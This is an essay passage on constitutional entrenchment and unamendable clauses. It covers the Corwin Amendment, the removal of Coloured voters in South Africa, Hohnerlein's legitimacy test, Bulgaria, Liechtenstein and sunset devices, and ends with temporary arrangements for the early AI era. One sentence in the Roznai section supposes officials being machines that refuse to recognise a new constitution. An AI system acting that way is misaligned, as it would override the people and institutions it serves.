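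A better defence of binding is that it restrains others. A minority may agree to live under a majority's government only if it has a promise that the majority cannot cancel. Outsiders need such promises too. Schwartzberg notes that the Athenians, though proud of changing their laws, entrenched some decrees on alliances and finance. The Protestants who accepted union with Britain in 1801 relied on a promise about their church, and a later majority withdrew it. But a group's ability to extract a promise reflects its power as much as its need. In 1989 Chile's outgoing dictatorship secured unelected senators and autonomy for the armed forces in exchange for a peaceful transition. Hohnerlein (2024), in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, calls such concessions a premium on social power, but he accepts that Chile's probably helped to prevent another coup.

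### An amendment to protect slavery for ever

In 1861 the United States Congress tried to reassure a minority, the slave states, by permanently protecting slavery in the constitution. By February seven of them had announced that they were leaving the Union, and Congress wanted to bring them back and keep the other eight. According to the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments*, Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio proposed that no constitutional amendment should ever "authorize or give to Congress the power to abolish or interfere" with a state's domestic institutions, including slavery. The House passed the proposal by 133 votes to 65 on 28 February, one day after a similar text had fallen short. The Senate followed by 24 to 12, exactly the two-thirds it needed. President James Buchanan signed the amendment, although presidents have no role in amendments. In his inaugural address, his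 successor, Abraham Lincoln, said he had no objection to making the protection "express and irrevocable", because he thought the constitution already implied it.

The Corwin Amendment failed to prevent the Civil War, and only a few states ratified it. Ohio and Maryland later rescinded their ratifications. According to a reply from the National Archives to a reader, Illinois acted through a convention when Congress had specified legislatures, and the archive holds no documents showing that Kentucky or Rhode Island sent in their ratifications. Congress set no deadline, so the proposal is still formally pending. Rhode Island rescinded its ratification on 30 June 2026, and its General Assembly pointed out in the resolution that enough states could still ratify late, as they did in 1992 with an amendment proposed in 1789.

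If the states had ratified the Corwin Amendment in 1861, it would have banned any amendment giving Congress power over slavery in the states. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery four years later, would have faced that ban. *Stopping Time* (Bryant 2003) concludes that the ban would have failed because its text did not protect it from repeal, so it could have been removed and Congress then given power over slavery. Abolitionists could also have argued, more narrowly, that the ban covered only grants of power to Congress, whereas the first section of the Thirteenth Amendment abolishes slavery directly and only the second lets Congress enforce this.

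Constitutional amendment did not free most enslaved people by itself. In 1861 slavery was legal in 15 of 34 states, and nine states could block any amendment, so the slave states had a veto until the Civil War ended it. Eight of the 27 states that ratified the Thirteenth Amendment in 1865 were former Confederate states, which President Andrew Johnson was pressing to ratify as a condition of readmission. But the amendment made abolition national and hard to reverse. Kentucky and Delaware had stayed in the Union and refused to ratify it, and tens of thousands of people in Kentucky were still enslaved when it took effect. If the Corwin Amendment had taken effect and been irrevocable, their owners would have had a constitutional claim against any attempt by Congress to free those people.

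The case also shows a problem with defending permanent commitments as a way to protect minorities. Congress was protecting the slaveholding states, a real minority that feared a hostile majority, but the roughly four million people whose slavery the amendment would have made permanent had no vote on it.

### The voters of the Cape

In South Africa, by contrast, the majority undid a commitment that a minority needed. Before the country's four colonies united in 1910, the Cape let men vote regardless of race if they met certain qualifications. The South Africa Act, the new country's constitution, required a two-thirds vote of both houses of parliament sitting together to remove Cape voters on grounds of race. In 1936 parliament used that procedure to take Black voters off the common roll.

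The National Party government elected in 1948 wanted to do the same to Coloured voters, the South African term for people of mixed ancestry, but it lacked a two-thirds majority. In 1951 it passed a law to do so by ordinary majorities, and the appeal court annulled it the next year. Parliament then declared itself a high court with power to overrule the judges, but the appeal court annulled that law too. In 1955 the government enlarged the Senate from 48 seats to 89 and filled it with supporters. It also raised the number of appeal judges who would hear such cases to eleven. The joint sitting reached a two-thirds majority in February 1956, and the enlarged court upheld the result by ten votes to one.

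The government followed the amending procedure, but only after changing who took part in it. As with the Black Hills of the Sioux, the way out of the commitment helped only the side strong enough to arrange it. The entrenched clause kept Coloured voters on the roll for about five more years. An outright ban on amendment might have kept them there longer, but a party that could pack both the Senate and the court would probably have found a way past that too.

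The two cases differ in who could object afterwards. The people who lost power through abolition kept their votes and could argue for getting it back, while the Cape law took away the vote itself from the people it harmed.

### Judging a ban by what it protects

Yaniv Roznai rejects the complaint that eternity clauses amount to "necrocracy", or rule by the dead. He argues that the people keep their constituent power (the power to make a new constitution), so an eternity clause protects the living by stopping a temporary parliamentary majority from making changes reserved for the people as a whole.

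Roznai's reply is good only where people can in practice use their power to make a new constitution. Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador have procedures for calling a constituent assembly, but most countries have none, which makes it hard to tell the people's decision from a president's. Condé claimed the same authority for his referendum in Guinea as a genuine founding vote would have. Roznai's reply would also fail if officials were machines that refused to recognise a new constitution.

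Hohnerlein, a German constitutional lawyer, proposes a different test in the German Law Journal. He asks whether an entrenched rule helps make majority decisions acceptable to everyone, including those who lose the vote. He argues that broad agreement or popular participation at the founding cannot justify entrenchment, because neither explains why a rule should survive once only a minority supports it. He applies this test to each kind of entrenched content.

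| Content | Entrench it? | Make it unamendable? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum core of democracy, such as free and fair elections | yes | yes |
| The idea that people are free and equal, as in human dignity | yes | yes |
| Detailed individual rights | yes | no |
| Federal structure | possibly | no |
| A particular electoral system | generally no | no |
| Religious and cultural traditions | no | no |
| Economic policy, such as balanced budgets | no | no |

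Two of his examples show the costs of failing the test, even when a rule can be amended. Chile's dictatorship left behind an electoral system in which each district elected two members and the second-placed list usually won one of the seats. Changing it took a four-sevenths vote in both chambers, so the right could block reform until 2015, even after the left had won large majorities of the vote. Ireland entrenched a ban on abortion in 1983 and repealed it in 2018. Irish amendments need only simple majorities in parliament and a referendum, but campaigners still had to win a national vote before parliament could legislate.

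By Hohnerlein's standard, Portugal's protection of collective ownership should never have been unamendable, and the Corwin Amendment fails completely because it denied that people are free and equal. But the standard is little help when people apply it badly. Hohnerlein holds that the basic idea of free and equal persons is not open to reasonable disagreement, yet in 1861 two-thirds of both houses of Congress voted to exempt slavery from that idea. Someone must also decide which rights belong to the core, and Waldron's objection applies to that decision too.

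### Between permanent and ordinary

Drafters can protect a rule strongly and still leave a lawful way to change it. Under Bulgaria's 1991 constitution, only a Grand National Assembly, a special body of 400 members elected for the purpose, can adopt a new constitution, change the form of the state or government, or alter the rules about the Assembly itself. The last restriction stops the ordinary parliament from first loosening those rules and then making a protected change. Two-thirds of the ordinary parliament must vote to call the Assembly, which then needs two-thirds of its own members in three ballots on three different days. The Constitutional Court has read "form of government" broadly. In July 2024 it annulled much of a judicial reform that the ordinary parliament had passed with the required majority, partly because it thought only a Grand National Assembly could make such changes.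 By then Bulgaria had not called one since adopting its constitution, and a route that politicians find too difficult to use can work much like a ban.

Liechtenstein's voters can abolish their monarchy under a constitutional revision that Prince Hans-Adam II won by referendum in 2003. If 1,500 citizens request a vote and the voters agree to abolition, parliament must draft a republican constitution and put it to a second vote between one and two years later. The prince may submit a rival draft but has no veto, although other constitutional amendments need his consent. The delay gives voters time to reconsider, and the option of abolition supports the claim that the monarchy has their continuing consent. The procedure was also partly an argument for letting the prince keep his wide powers, which the same revision confirmed after he had threatened to leave the country if he lost.

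Drafters can also set an end date for a ban on amendments. The American constitution of 1787 barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress stop the import of slaves. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The delay caused harm, because South Carolina reopened its trade in 1803 and traders brought in about 40,000 Africans before the deadline. But unlike Corwin's text, the ban on amendments expired on its own.

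In Canada, a legislature may declare that a law applies despite certain rights in the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The rights themselves don't expire, but the declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. Legislatures normally sit for no more than five years, so voters can elect a new one before each renewal. Renewal can still become routine. Quebec has used the power often, and in 2024 it renewed its declaration for a law on religious symbols.

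Scheduled review comes closest to Jefferson's plan, and in 1816 he recommended that Virginia review its constitution every nineteen or twenty years. Fourteen American states now ask voters at fixed intervals of 10 to 20 years whether to call a constitutional convention. New Yorkers voted no in 2017 by more than four to one, and no such vote has led to a convention since Rhode Island's in 1984. Michigan will vote on the question in November 2026. The results count against Madison's fear that periodic revision would breed factions, though a yes-or-no question is much milder than the automatic expiry Jefferson proposed. The votes are also better evidence of consent than the tacit assent Madison relied on, because voters have actually answered.

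These devices can be combined. A constitution could forbid changes to a new principle for about a generation, while people get used to it, and afterwards allow them only if large majorities approve them in two votes five years apart. An election would usually fall between the votes, so the principle would be harder to change in a passing mood or under a single dominant government.

### Temporary arrangements for the early AI era

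Writers who worry that AI could make institutions permanent have generally argued for keeping early arrangements open. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that humanity should make itself safe from catastrophe, then reflect for a long time before making irreversible choices. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to make some things permanent, such as free speech and the ability to move between societies, to keep the future open. This is close to Hohnerlein's case for protecting the core of democracy, and it raises the same problem of who decides what to protect.

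Rose Hadshar and MacAskill have proposed Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a model for an international project to build advanced AI. Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States about 61 percent of the ownership and votes. Definitive agreements replaced them in 1973, and the American share fell as other countries used the system more. Governments that would not have accepted permanent American control could accept it for a few years, much as coffee producers accepted quotas they could renegotiate.

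Time limits may be most valuable in this period because generational turnover, which Jefferson relied on to bring in people with different views, could slow or stop. MacAskill's summary for Forethought suggests that people may soon live indefinitely, choose the preferences of the beings that succeed them, and fix their own beliefs so that nothing can change them. Jefferson's term for a commitment ends when half the adults alive at its start have died, so it would never end if nobody died. A fixed expiry date would still arrive, but someone would have to enforce it. By then the arrangement might have given one party enough power to refuse, as Britain found when China passed a security law for Hong Kong 27 years before China's promise of autonomy was due to expire.
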